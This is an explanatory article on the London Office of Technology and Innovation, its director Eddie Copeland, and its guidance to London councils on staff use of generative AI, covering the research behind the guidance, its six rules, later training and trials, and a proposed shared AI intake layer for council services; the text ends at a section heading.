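# Eddie Copeland, LOTI and guidance on generative AI for local government

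## What LOTI is and how its 2023 guidance was made

The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) is a membership body through which London's councils work together on technology, data and new ways of running services. Eddie Copeland has directed it since 2019. In September 2023 LOTI published guidance for councils on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code in response to a written request. By then, council staff had begun trying tools such as ChatGPT at work, while many councils were still working out a policy on them.

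London has 33 local authorities: 32 boroughs and the City of London. Borough councils run most local public services. The Local Government Association (LGA), the national membership body for English councils, lists social care for adults and children, housing, schools, licensing and planning among councils' responsibilities. This work produces a lot of text, including case notes, call logs, letters and committee papers, and much of it concerns people in difficulty. Two other bodies cover the whole city. The Greater London Authority (GLA) is the Mayor's administration, and London Councils represents all 33 authorities.

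### A body that can advise but not bind

LOTI was set up to reduce duplication among London boroughs, which were buying their own systems, running similar projects separately and recording data in ways that did not match. The draft business plan, the Greater London Authority (GLA)'s *London Office for Technology & Innovation* (2018), called this a "digital collaboration deficit". LOTI was planned as a small office with three staff and £440,000 a year, with £100,000 each from the GLA and London Councils and the rest from about eight boroughs paying £30,000 each. The Mayor's founding decision, the GLA's *MD2373 London Office of Technology and Innovation*, required at least six boroughs for LOTI to go ahead. It opened in July 2019 with fifteen boroughs.

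LOTI had 27 borough members by October 2023, just after the AI guidance came out, and has 28 now. The latest funding decision, the Greater London Authority's *DD2789 London Office of Technology and Innovation*, lists 13 staff and a core budget of £1 million a year. The GLA and London Councils still give up to £100,000 each, and the intended borough fee is £33,000. The GLA's share of running costs has therefore fallen from about 23% to about 10%, and LOTI depends mainly on what the boroughs pay. Copeland wrote for LOTI (2026) that it ran 105 events and trained 1,797 people in the year to June 2026, including 600 in writing prompts, the requests that a user types into an AI tool.

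LOTI has no authority over the boroughs. According to the business plan, it was not to try to control their technology spending or decisions, and its core members would be a "coalition of the willing". Boroughs join by choice and can leave. The GLA counts departures among the main risks to LOTI because a council short of money may stop paying the fee. LOTI's guides are open to every London borough, member or not, and no borough has to follow them. Councils must still follow their own policies and the law, including data protection and equality law.

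The value of such advice is hard to measure. LOTI commissioned the Greater London Authority, one of its funders, to assess its work. The resulting *Evaluation of the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI)* (2024) found that members were overwhelmingly positive, both in a survey and in interviews with six senior digital leaders. It estimated that one project, a set of standard data-sharing agreements, had potentially saved £1.4 million of staff time. It could not establish value for money for LOTI's guides and resources, which numbered more than fifty by then, but noted that the guides cost little to produce. Shared software was less successful than shared knowledge because boroughs differed in their needs and in what they could afford to invest.

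### Copeland and the limits of technology

Copeland came to LOTI from Nesta, the innovation foundation, where he was director of government innovation. Say (2019) reported the appointment that May in *Eddie Copeland to head London Office of Technology and Innovation*. Earlier, he had headed the technology unit at the think tank Policy Exchange. LGC's *Eddie Copeland, LOTI*, a biography on a conference site, credits him with seven think tank reports on how governments use technology and data.

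In one of those reports, *Small Pieces Loosely Joined*, Copeland (2015) made an argument he has returned to since, that digital government could not mean "bolting new technology on to old ways of working". Part of his case was that IT takes up only 3–6% of a typical council's budget, so making it cheaper saves little, and larger savings have to come from changing how the rest is spent. A better online form can even raise costs, because more people will ask for the service while the work behind the form stays the same. He also thought it was a mistake to put the IT department in charge of reform, because reform meant reorganising the whole council, from senior executives to front-line staff.

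Copeland also complained that some 375 councils in England and Wales were tackling the same problems separately. He proposed regional offices that would pool and analyse councils' data. In 2016 he described Nesta's pilots of the idea with the GLA and more than a dozen London boroughs, and coordinating the London programme later became one of the jobs planned for LOTI. In *Reaping the benefits of collaboration on technology and innovation piece by piece* (2026), he applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that regions should divide up the experiments. One council might test AI on social care inboxes while another tests it on housing complaints, and both would learn faster. In a May 2026 article in *Latest insights from LOTI*, he discussed the conditions councils need if AI is to bring them any value.

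### Why ChatGPT was a different problem

Councils had some AI before ChatGPT, such as software that predicted demand or a chatbot on the website. Each system did one job. Someone had to buy and install it, which gave the council several chances to ask what it was for and what data went into it.

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, needed only a browser and a question in ordinary English. In LOTI's *Survey Launch* (2023), LOTI researcher Sam Nutt noted that some of its first 100 million users already worked in local government, in teams across the council rather than in digital or IT. A transport officer could use it to draft a briefing and a communications officer to mock up a poster. Nobody had to approve a purchase, so this use did not go through the usual checks.

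The tools had faults that a new user might not expect. A text generator composes its answers by using what it has learned from an enormous body of writing about which words tend to follow which, so a fluent sentence may not be true. A false statement that a tool presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Bias in the training material can also appear in the output, and the free tools of 2023 were poor at local context, as LOTI warned staff in its *Generative AI Guidance for Council Officers* (2023). There was also a privacy risk, because text that an officer pasted into a free public tool might go outside the council.

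Nutt held that developers might reduce these faults but that councils would still be accountable for the tools they used. If a letter to a tenant gives an invented deadline, the tenant will blame the council. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, had already issued some general guidance. LOTI wanted guidance more specific to local government, and began by asking what people were doing.

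### The survey and the wider research

LOTI ran a public survey from 26 April to 26 May 2023 on how people in local government were using generative AI and how they might use it in future. The survey was open to anyone with a view, including council staff in or out of digital teams, in Britain or abroad, as well as developers, academics and campaigners. LOTI also interviewed council officers and other experts, held two roundtables and did desk research. According to LOTI's *Guidance on Generative AI*, the page that presents the finished documents, the research behind its findings report took place in June and July.

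The survey had 37 respondents from across local councils, according to Government Transformation's *LOTI publishes guidance for local councils on using GenAI*. Over a third were not aware of any use of generative AI in their organisation. The rest included early adopters who used it to write documents or to generate and check computer code.

A third of 37 is about a dozen people, and even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points either way on that share. These respondents instead came across the invitation and chose to reply, and people already interested in AI were probably the most likely to do so. If a good third of even this group had noticed no use, generative AI may well have been rarer still among council staff at large. But "not aware of any use" is weak evidence of no use, since it is easy to miss that a colleague has ChatGPT open in a browser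 tab.

A survey like this can collect examples. One officer who drafts briefings with ChatGPT is enough to show that it happens, and a thoughtful objection is useful whether or not it is typical. Several respondents warned that the tools could get things wrong or make them up. Another foresaw residents using AI to write to councils, causing "an increase in work which can only be dealt with by AI". The responses also included a concern that using AI to support vulnerable residents could damage the relationship between people and their council.

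*Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) reports a larger survey of 938 people working in education, health, social work and the emergency services in the UK. It found that 45% knew of generative AI being used around them and 22% used it themselves. LOTI's respondents seem to have been somewhat more aware of it, as one would expect if those keen on AI were the ones who replied, although the two surveys covered different workforces. Only 32% of the 938 thought their workplace had clear guidance, which is more relevant to LOTI's purposes.

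The 2023 picture was soon out of date. In the LGA's survey of English councils, first run in February 2024 and updated from late that year, 91% of respondents were using or exploring AI, most commonly generative AI.

### What councils were using it for

Nutt summarised the findings on 6 September 2023 in LOTI's *The State of Play of AI in Local Government* and sorted the uses into three kinds: by individual staff, within the council's own systems and services, and by the public in ways that affect the council.

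In most authorities only individual use was happening, typically by officers whose jobs involve a lot of research and writing, with some coding.

Building AI into council systems was still at the stage of experiment, and the experiments were patchy. Some boroughs held hackathons, and others worked with technology companies or universities. In some councils it came down to an enterprising officer with rare skills, usually working in their spare time. The most popular ideas were:

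- a search tool for documents that were already public, such as HR policies and the papers of council meetings
- automatic logging of call centre conversations, with generative AI then used to analyse the transcripts
- automated letters to residents on matters that were not sensitive

None of the three is closely involved in decisions about a person's care, housing or benefits, though call transcripts can contain a lot of private detail. Councils mostly told LOTI they wanted low-risk, high-reward projects. They disagreed about what counted as low risk, and Nutt expected the answer to change over time even within one council. He therefore doubted that a fixed risk scale would help, and preferred a process that let each authority judge a project in light of the authority's own circumstances.

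Councils had least control over the public's use of generative AI, which had so far mainly affected job applications. Nutt also foresaw fraud using deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio of a real person) and automated letter-writing campaigns too large for a council to answer. He admitted that LOTI did not yet have solutions. He generally advised councils to adapt the service instead of defending the old way of running it, and to involve service designers from the start, which is close to what Copeland had been arguing since 2015.

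Officers were anxious about their jobs too. Nutt thought AI might replace staff only in call centres, because councils were looking for savings there. The research had found no sign that councils planned to displace many jobs soon.

### The four documents and who wrote them

LOTI published four documents, each with a different purpose.

| Document | Intended reader | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for Local Authority Leaders | Leaders who need the basics | One double-sided sheet on what generative AI is, what it might do for a council and how to prepare for it |
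| Guidance for All Staff | Any council officer | Tips on writing prompts, six rules for responsible use and a worked example |
| State of Play Report | Anyone wanting the research findings | A snapshot of views from local authorities in summer 2023 |
| Guidance for CIOs | Chief information officers, data leaders and people in similar roles | Technical advice, governance, how to develop a use and a bank of possible uses |

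LOTI's *Generative AI Guidance for Local Authority Leaders* (2023) covers two of Nutt's three kinds of use and omits the one involving the public. One is AI as a personal assistant. The other is AI that a council applies to its own data, which LOTI expected to bring more benefit at a higher initial cost. The sheet lists this under the heading "fine-tuning", a term that strictly means training an existing model further on new material, but LOTI used it for applying a model to internal data in general.

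All four documents are LOTI's, and Copeland's name is not on them. Nutt, listed by The Living Library as a Researcher and Data Ethicist, wrote the articles that launched the survey and presented the results. The AI software company Faculty assisted with the research in June 2023 and is credited for this in both the leaders' and the staff guides. It also worked with LOTI on the guide for chief information officers, the most technical of the four. Faculty brought expertise that a small team lacked, but it sells AI and so stands to gain when councils adopt the technology.

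LOTI released the documents in editable form, under a licence that lets others adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they credit LOTI and share the result on the same terms. It also expected to revise them, and in both short guides it promised an update on Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant soon to be added to the office software council staff already used.

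## Setting rules for staff who use AI tools

Most of the AI use that LOTI found in 2023 came from individual officers acting on their own initiative, so staff needed rules before anyone else did. In Nutt's article presenting the guidance, LOTI gave six. Officers using tools like ChatGPT should:

1. take responsibility for whatever the AI produces
2. keep to the law and to the council's data policies
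3. never give the tool residents' private information
4. check that the output suits the local political and social setting
5. say so when AI played a significant part in a public communication or in anything important
6. make decisions themselves instead of leaving them to AI

LOTI explained each rule in a sentence or two in the staff guide. It did not suggest how to enforce the rules, which would have been up to each council, although some are easy to break without anybody noticing.

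### The rules in practice

Accountability comes first because, in LOTI's words, "Officers and councils can't blame the AI". LOTI therefore concluded that officers should use a tool only where they can easily check and correct the result. A planning officer who knows the borough's local plan can safely ask for a plainer version of a paragraph about it, but should not ask for a summary of tax law, because they could not spot a mistake in it. A breach usually comes to light when someone queries a figure or a legal reference and the officer cannot say where it came from.

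Officers whose councils had no AI policy yet might have assumed that no rules applied. In its second rule, LOTI pointed out that councils already had rules on handling data, and told officers to follow those as a priority. In practice, before pasting a document into a tool, an officer needs to find out whether the council allows the tool and what its rules are for that document. IT staff might discover a breach in their logs, for example if an officer has used a work email address to open an account with a service the council has not approved.

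LOTI's one absolute ban for staff was on uploading residents' private information, because of the risk of a privacy breach. Deleting the name is often not enough, because the law defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable living person. A note about a wheelchair user with three children on a named street may still identify the family. Nobody can tell from a finished letter whether the officer uploaded private information to write it, so the council may learn of the breach only from network records, the officer or a leak.

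The fourth rule covers local knowledge that an officer has but a general tool lacks. Someone drafting a notice about a new cycle lane may remember that residents fought the last one and that a councillor promised them a second consultation. ChatGPT's draft won't include this unless the officer types it in. LOTI told officers to correct such gaps, or not to use AI for the task if they couldn't. It also warned of bias in what the tools wrote about women and Black people, among others. Breaches of the rule tend to be public, such as a letter that could have come from any town or one that sends people to an office that has closed.

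LOTI asked for disclosure so that colleagues and residents could trust officers' use of AI. It did not define "significantly" or "important". Correcting the spelling in an email presumably does not count, while drafting most of a committee report does. A line at the foot of the document is enough. In *Hi, how can I help?* (2026), Stein found a handful of Lewisham Council reports with a note that Copilot had helped and that officers had reviewed the results for accuracy. The council refused to release the AI policy behind the note. Undisclosed use is hard to detect because AI text can easily pass for an officer's own.

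The last rule rested on the claim that generative AI can neither evaluate information to make a decision nor explain the decision as a human would. An officer could ask ChatGPT to make a refusal letter clearer, but had to read the application and decide to refuse it first. Someone who can defend a decision only by pointing to the tool's output has broken the rule. Someone who ranks applications using only AI summaries has arguably broken it too, because the ranking then depends on which facts the tool included.

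### A briefing in three prompts

LOTI's staff guide includes a worked example in which a researcher in a council's transport team wants to brief their director on a think tank report that proposes a new transport solution.

The researcher first pastes a four-page summary of the report into ChatGPT and asks it to explain the proposal in three paragraphs of at most 500 words in total, using only that text. The answer doesn't explain how the proposal differs from the status quo, so the researcher asks for a 500-word summary with a paragraph on why the solution is novel. The content is now right, but the director prefers a different style. The researcher takes an earlier one-page briefing that the director approved of, checks it for private information, pastes it in and asks ChatGPT to match its format. Because ChatGPT wrote most of the text, the researcher adds a footnote saying so and links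 to the two documents used.

The example follows most of LOTI's tips on writing prompts: give specific instructions, break the task into stages, supply an outline, and evaluate each answer before asking the next question. (The remaining tip, asking the AI to play an expert, does not come up.)

The researcher's knowledge becomes important after ChatGPT's first answer. Its three paragraphs do roughly what the prompt required and may contain nothing false, but the researcher sees the gap because they know how transport works now and what a director will want to ask. A new recruit using the same prompt might well have sent the first version to the director.

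The second prompt carries a risk that LOTI did not discuss. If the four-page summary does not compare the proposal with current practice, ChatGPT may make up a comparison when asked for a paragraph on what is new. Telling it to use only the pasted text makes this less likely but does not rule it out, so staff should check the new paragraph against the source. The third prompt has a similar weakness, because ChatGPT could copy facts from the old briefing as well as its style.

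LOTI estimated that the officer "might save an hour or two of reading and writing time" and gave no breakdown. Four pages take about ten minutes to read, so most of the saving must come from writing, unless the officer would otherwise have read the full report. Suppose the briefing would take two and a half hours by hand. With 20 minutes of prompting and 30 minutes of checking against the summary, the officer saves an hour and 40 minutes. If they have to look up a doubtful claim in the full report and checking takes an hour and a half instead, the saving falls to 40 minutes. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on checking, which is also the step a busy officer is most tempted to skip.

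### What leaders and chief information officers had to arrange

An officer cannot test a model for bias or set up an appeals process. LOTI assigned those jobs to the council's leaders in the double-sided sheet it wrote for them.

LOTI told leaders that all staff would need some ability to use generative AI well and responsibly, and that data teams would need serious expertise to deploy it. It said data and digital leaders should get the council's data and systems ready. The council's data strategy should include AI guidance covering ethics and information governance (the rules on how an organisation handles information). LOTI also wanted designers to rethink services with AI to make them better, "not just cheaper".

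Leaders were to have models evaluated for success and bias, both during development and after launch. One test would be to change only the person's sex or name in a set of invented case notes and compare the model's summaries. Repeating the test matters because a supplier may update the model, or staff may start using it for people the first test did not cover.

Residents were to have a straightforward way of appealing against "any automated or AI-informed decisions". This broad wording covers a housing decision that an officer made after reading an AI summary, as well as one that software made alone. But residents can't challenge the use of an AI summary they don't know about, so the appeal depends on the council disclosing it.

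LOTI pointed leaders to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for disclosure about whole systems. Central government drew up this common form, on which public bodies explain in plain terms what an algorithmic tool does and why they use it, then give more detail about the data, the model, human oversight and risks. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, ran the scheme, and councils could choose whether to take part. A council might file a record for a system that summarises call logs, but not for a single briefing, where the footnote is enough.

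Voluntary publication has not settled how open councils are about AI. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) set out to map AI use across the London boroughs and noted that it was unclear how transparent the new AI policies were or how anyone could scrutinise them.

This account of the guide for chief information officers relies on reports in two trade publications. According to UKAuthority, LOTI told chief information officers to start from the outcome they wanted instead of using generative AI for its own sake. It also told them to review possible uses often, because the technology was changing quickly, and to watch for new legislation. For high-risk uses, it suggested safe testing environments and synthetic data (invented records that resemble real ones). These let a team find out how a system fails without exposing residents' details. The suggested uses included debugging code and translating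 it between programming languages.

Government Transformation reported that LOTI also advised digital and IT services to put infrastructure and safeguards in place for future uses. The advice on decisions seems to have been looser than the rule in the staff guide, which an officer reading only that guide would have taken to rule out AI for all decisions. LOTI accepted generative AI for certain tasks and some "operational decision-making", but said humans should make the judgement calls that require accountability.

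### Why the same case notes may go into one tool and not another

LOTI's list of uses for leaders included summarising case notes, but an officer who pasted those notes into ChatGPT would have broken the third rule. The advice is consistent because whether staff may enter case notes depends on who controls the tool.

When an officer uses a free public chatbot, they accept the company's standard terms, and the council has no contract of its own. The council cannot decide how long the company keeps the text or whether it uses the text to train future models, and may not even know that the officer shared it. When a council applies a model to its own data, it can settle these points beforehand, choose a supplier, limit who sees the notes, keep a log and assess the risks to residents.

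Controlling the data solves the privacy problem but not the others. A summary that omits a child's old injury is just as dangerous when it comes from a council's own system, and may be more so because staff are likely to trust a tool their employer has provided. LOTI's advice to leaders on bias testing and appeals therefore matters even when no data leaves the council.

Staff could more easily tell public chatbots from the council's own systems in 2023, when the chatbots were on separate websites. Today an officer may have Copilot open under the council's Microsoft account in one window and a personal chatbot account in another, and the two look much alike. A rule for 2026 would have to name the approved tools and state what kind of information may go into each.

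### What has aged since 2023

The list of tools is the most obviously dated part of the staff guide. For text, LOTI named ChatGPT and Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in early 2024. It listed "Windows 365 Copilot" as coming soon, which Microsoft now sells as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

LOTI also told ChatGPT users to switch off "Chat history and training". OpenAI has since split this into two settings, so the instruction is out of date. Switching it off gave only partial protection, because OpenAI still received the text. The instruction did not give officers permission to paste in residents' details.

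In June 2026, LOTI's page for the guidance still carried the four documents from 2023, without the promised update on Copilot. The nearest thing is LOTI's January 2024 article, *Using Copilot in Local Government*, in which Anna Humpleby wrote up a meeting where two councils described their trials. It draws the sensible lessons that councils should involve data protection and cyber security staff early, give licences to people with a real use for them, and talk honestly with staff about the tools they already use. But the article is a report of a meeting and does not set rules for using Copilot.

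LOTI seems to have focused on exchange between councils instead. In 2024 it set up a working group on Copilot and Gemini, now called the Generative AI Adoption Working Group. The group meets monthly within a network of more than 200 officers, according to LOTI's *Responsible AI*. These meetings probably keep up with changes in the products better than a PDF can, but they mostly help the people who attend.

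Central government's early advice has aged too, but it was replaced. The *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* also named ChatGPT and Bard, and a broader framework had superseded it by the end of January 2024. Officials later revised that framework and widened it beyond generative AI in the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*. Nutt had told the journalist Sarah Wray, for *City CIOs urged to lay the foundations for generative AI*, that AI policies were useful but not a complete solution, and that councils would have to update them regularly.

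### Whether the ban on AI decisions still stands

LOTI's claim that generative AI cannot evaluate information was too strong even in 2023. The same guide recommended "gap-checking", such as asking ChatGPT for three persuasive counter-arguments to an officer's own writing, which is a kind of evaluation. Today's models can assess a long file against a set of criteria and give reasons for the result. Croydon Council has built a prototype that reads a complaint, flags possible safeguarding concerns and checks a draft reply against the points it found.

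The second half of the claim, about explanation, is more convincing. A model can produce a fluent justification for almost anything, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. People also invent reasons afterwards, but a manager can question an officer, check the answer against the file and hold the officer to it.

Accountability is a stronger reason for the ban than any limit of the technology. However capable the model is, someone at the council has to be able to explain a decision to a resident, change it if it is wrong and answer for it to councillors or a court.

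However, an institution can be accountable for decisions that no individual made. If a council's software works out a bill from fixed rules, the council is responsible for the bill even though no officer calculated it. Accountability on its own therefore requires that somebody chose the system, tested it, and can explain and overturn its results, but not that a person decides every case.

An officer who decides on their own to let a chatbot settle a case meets none of those conditions. Nobody has approved or tested that use, and the resident does not know there is anything to appeal against. The ban is still right as a rule for individual staff, but it is too blunt for systems that a council sets up deliberately. The law on automated decisions makes finer distinctions.

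### Training, ready-made prompts and checklists

LOTI's later help for staff has concentrated on skills and practical tools. Its most popular course was prompt writing, which 600 people studied in the year to June 2026. On 13 October 2026, LOTI ran a one-hour online workshop for council officers who are not AI experts. Participants had to join on a council device and have access to Copilot or Gemini. These requirements steer people towards tools their employer knows about, whereas the 2023 guide linked to public websites.

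Attendance at AI training is a poor measure of what staff do afterwards. In LOTI's *London Prompt & Productivity Library* (2026), Vindy Hansra, who leads digital and data transformation at Croydon, said the council's prompt sessions drew good numbers and positive feedback, but then "not much changed". Staff went back to full inboxes and forgot what they had learned. Hansra argued that a housing officer with a backlog of case notes does not want to become a prompt engineer.

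Croydon therefore gave people tested prompts to copy and adapt. Hansra built a larger version for LOTI's members, and it launched as a pilot in July 2026. Users choose their office software and AI assistant, then see material for those tools. Some guides give a prompt for each stage of a task, such as answering a freedom of information request or preparing a cabinet paper. Short cards explain features that councils already pay for, such as comparing two documents side by side.

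One card is for checking case notes. The officer copies a prompt into Copilot, which looks for inferences presented as observed facts, unverified information from third parties, and unsupported statements about risk. This could be valuable, because a guess recorded as fact can affect a family for years. But real case notes are full of residents' private information, which LOTI told staff in 2023 never to upload. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if the officer uses an assistant that the council has approved for such data.

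The library may well suit busy staff better than a course. Hansra reported that staff became more confident with use, but neither Croydon nor LOTI has published figures on time saved or errors avoided. LOTI's *Prompt & Productivity Library pilot* presents the project as a way to find out what helps. A ready-made prompt also cannot give staff the knowledge that the transport researcher needed to notice what ChatGPT's first answer left out.

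Councils elsewhere have asked for similar help. In April 2026 officials at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) heard from 60 councils about responsible AI. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) records complaints that existing guidance was fragmented, was too high-level for day-to-day decisions, and lacked minimum expectations for all councils. The ministry planned workshops that summer to help develop a template for council AI policies. LOTI's six rules are short and concrete, so they are hardly too high-level, but no borough has to adopt them as a minimum.

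LOTI's *AI Procurement Information Governance Checklists* (2026) take teams that buy AI through data protection and equality law at each stage of a procurement. They accompany an LGA guide, to which LOTI contributed, that sets out the same duties by job role. Some of the tasks take under an hour and others take months. An officer who only wants to write a better prompt does not need the checklists, but they are relevant to whether the AI assistant on that officer's laptop was a safe purchase. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people. Victoria Blyth, who leads LOTI's information governance work, argued in January 2025 that the structure of a DPIA is helpful even where the law does not require one.

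LOTI has most recently turned to the use of AI in meetings. It has hosted forums on automated minute-taking and joined 25 councils in a trial of Minute, a government-built transcription tool. The LGA's *Community led innovation in local government* covers the trial. In October 2026 Sarbjit Bakhshi of LOTI published an article arguing that councils can use AI effectively in meetings if they change how they view the technology. The 2023 rules are especially relevant to meetings because a transcript of a case conference is full of personal data, and minutes may become the official record of what a committee decided. Whoever signs off the minutes is accountable for them, and can notice an omission only if they attended the meeting or check the recording.

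## Bringing AI into council services and keeping people in control

An officer can draft a briefing with Copilot without the rest of the council changing how it works. But a council that uses AI to handle repair requests or social care referrals has to connect it to records, change people's jobs and decide who is accountable for mistakes. Copeland addressed this harder problem in May 2026, in LOTI's *Putting in place the enabling conditions for AI*, after visiting the leadership teams of several London boroughs, who all wanted to know how to get the most out of AI. He thought many organisations were looking for the right product, and told them that "you cannot procure your way out of hard organisational change".

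### Technology, data, people and process

Copeland described AI as a bridge from residents' needs to results at scale, supported by four pillars: technology, data, people and process. A hypothetical example shows how each pillar can fail. A council buys an assistant that reads tenants' messages and books repairs. If the old repairs system cannot exchange data with other software, an officer has to retype every booking. If the property records are wrong, the assistant repeats the errors faster, sending plumbers to the wrong flats. Tenants who had no say in the design may keep phoning. And if the council employs no more plumbers than before, tenants spend less time waiting to book a repair but more time waiting for a plumber.

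He offered no case studies or figures for the four pillars, and almost any failed project can be found to have a weak one. They are more useful as questions to ask before spending money than as explanations for failure.

Copeland warns that councils have set up their purchasing for huge IT systems, so they can struggle to test a tool that costs tens of pounds. They also tend to sign contracts for several years, while he says a new AI product can overtake the last one within five months. Shorter contracts would help, although each new purchase requires another round of legal and security checks. He also asked whether councils knew what would happen to them if a major AI supplier collapsed tomorrow.

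That risk grows if staff lose the skills to do the work themselves. An experienced social worker can correct an AI draft because they have written hundreds of assessments. Copeland worried that after three years of AI drafting, staff might no longer be able to judge the drafts, and called this a "skills debt". He cited no evidence for this prediction, but a council whose staff had lost those skills could not easily go back to working by hand if its supplier failed.

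He also warned against automating contact in which people need to be "seen, heard and validated by a real human being". Someone reporting a missed bin collection probably does not need that, but someone ringing about council tax just after their partner has died may need it very much. A council that sorts contacts only by subject would treat that call as a routine transaction.

### Small trials or one project that must work

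Copeland wanted councils to try new tools in very small steps, run several trials at once and judge the return on all of them together. He objected to demands for a full business case before a trial begins, because nobody knows the benefits then and teams have to make them up. Some leaders had told him they "only have time for one innovation this year", and that it must work and produce savings they can take out of the budget.

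In this invented example, a council receives 2,000 freedom of information requests a year. It times a sample and finds that each request takes six hours of staff time, at £30 an hour. Its baseline, the measurement it will judge any change against, is therefore 12,000 hours or £360,000 a year. It then runs five AI trials in different services. Each trial costs £8,000 and has a one-in-five chance of working.

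The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The council therefore has a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 20% from a single trial. If the trial on information requests succeeds and cuts the time to five hours, it saves £60,000 a year, more than the £40,000 that all five trials cost.

Running five trials instead of one reduces the risk of ending up with nothing, but it does not improve the average return on each pound, since five trials also cost five times as much. The reduction in risk depends on the trials failing for separate reasons, and in a council with poor records, all five may fail because of those records.

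If requests rise to 2,400 the next year, at five hours each they take 12,000 hours, the same as before, and the finance director sees no saving. Only the baseline of six hours per request shows that the work would otherwise have cost £72,000 more. In *Baselining, the key to unlocking value in local government using AI*, Sarbjit Bakhshi of LOTI argued that a council's total spending cannot show what a new technology has saved. LOTI had seen many good implementations in London, but councils had often not measured the efficiencies, and had justified the technology afterwards with benefits that nobody had tracked. Bakhshi added that knowing what a service costs helps a council decide whether to adjust or redesign it.

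The same example also supports the leaders' case. Councils must by law set a balanced budget, and avoiding £72,000 of cost does not close a budget gap. Even in the first year, the 2,000 hours saved amount to little more than one full-time post, and the council gets the cash only if it cuts that post or leaves it vacant. Five trials also need the attention of five managers. Copeland conceded in his July 2026 annual review for LOTI that few councils have the time, resources or appetite for risk to build new service models alongside their daily work. LOTI now plans a shared Centre for New Public Services to do some of this work for them.

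Leaders can reasonably demand firm savings from a change that other councils have already measured. If they demand the same from an untested use of AI, they will mostly get a confident-looking forecast. A council could put proven changes into its savings plan and set aside a small fixed sum for trials, without counting on any return from them.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

To show how badly organisations run trials, Copeland wrote that 95% of AI initiatives never get beyond the pilot. He credited the figure to Forbes without naming an article, but he may have meant *Why 95% Of AI Pilots Fail* by the contributor Andrea Hill. That article took the number from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab.

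The MIT researchers worked from January to June 2025. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. They reported, as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value and that most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A tool can be used every day without having a measurable effect on profit and loss, and that measure suits companies better than councils.

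The underlying numbers do not support the headline either. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out that the 5% was a share of all the organisations surveyed. Of these, 60% had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that had not run a pilot. Among those that had, one in four had put a tool into use by the time of the survey, and some of the others may have done so later.

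Copeland's figure is therefore wrong as he stated it, though the MIT report's wording made the mistake easy to make. His argument for baselines does not depend on the figure. LOTI's own experience of unmeasured savings in London is more relevant, even though LOTI has not quantified it.

### From a list of ideas to one shared front door

LOTI had already looked for promising uses of AI in adult social care and housing, two services under heavy pressure. In July 2024 it published two reports by Faculty, which Nutt introduced in *How should councils approach using AI in adults social care*. Faculty interviewed more than 18 people across London boroughs and drew up about 20 ideas. Borough staff scored the ideas for impact, and Faculty's data scientists scored them for technical feasibility. The social care shortlist included sorting requests for help by priority and transcribing meetings, which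 LOTI has since helped to test through Minute. The housing shortlist included detecting damp and matching households to properties. Nutt noticed that officers preferred quick wins to ideas that might transform a service, which he thought understandable given their budgets.

In 2026 LOTI started from a problem that several services shared. Residents were using generative AI to write freedom of information requests, challenges to parking fines, council tax queries and subject access requests (requests for the personal data a council holds about them). LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* (2026) describes submissions as becoming more frequent and more complex, a trend sometimes called "Agentic Flooding". A respondent to LOTI's 2023 survey had predicted something similar. The paper gives no counts, so the size of the increase is unclear.

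LOTI responded by studying agentic AI, which carries out tasks with several steps, using other software, instead of only answering a request. The study began on 17 April 2026 with a plan for five short rounds of work over six to eight weeks. At a workshop on 5 May, borough staff mapped how they handled information requests, subject access requests, council tax enquiries and adult social care, including the "front door" where people first ask for help. LOTI then worked with Barking and Dagenham Council and the trade association techUK on ways to deliver the idea. They surveyed techUK's members about the tools on the market and considered how boroughs might build their own.

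LOTI concluded that councils should use one reusable AI layer instead of building a separate tool for every service. The layer would receive requests, ask for missing evidence, summarise what people sent, flag risks and pass a structured pack to the case systems councils already have. This makes sense because the services share many early difficulties, such as long messages and missing documents. But boroughs' differing needs held back LOTI's earlier attempts at shared software and could do so again. Leaving each council's case system in place reduces this problem, although somebody still has to connect the layer to each system.

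This was a design exercise. LOTI based its indicative timelines on assumptions about team size, and has reported no live service or test results. Its next steps were to share knowledge and make the case to senior leaders.

### One information request through the layer

LOTI listed what the layer would do but didn't publish an example, so this one is invented. A resident wants to know why the council spends so much on temporary accommodation and asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot writes three pages with 14 numbered questions, and the resident sends them all to the council. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the council normally has 20 working days to answer.

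The request goes first to the intake layer, which prompts the resident to specify the years covered and whether "spending" includes staff. The layer separates out one question about the resident's own homelessness application, because that is a subject access request and may need proof of identity. It merges the remaining 13 questions into six and flags that a table of families by street could identify people. The council's case system then receives a pack containing the original letter, the resident's replies, the summary and the warning.

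An officer then compares the summary with the letter, gets the figures from the housing team, decides whether the law allows the council to withhold anything, and approves the reply. If the summary omits a question and the officer does not notice, the answer will be incomplete and the resident can complain to the ICO. The AI layer saves reading time and some correspondence, but the housing team still has to find the figures. If finding them is most of the work, the council will have moved the bottleneck, as Copeland warned.

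In this case the officer makes the decision. That is harder to ensure in social care, because if AI ranks referrals by urgency and busy staff simply work down the list, the ranking may in effect determine who waits.

### When a decision is solely automated

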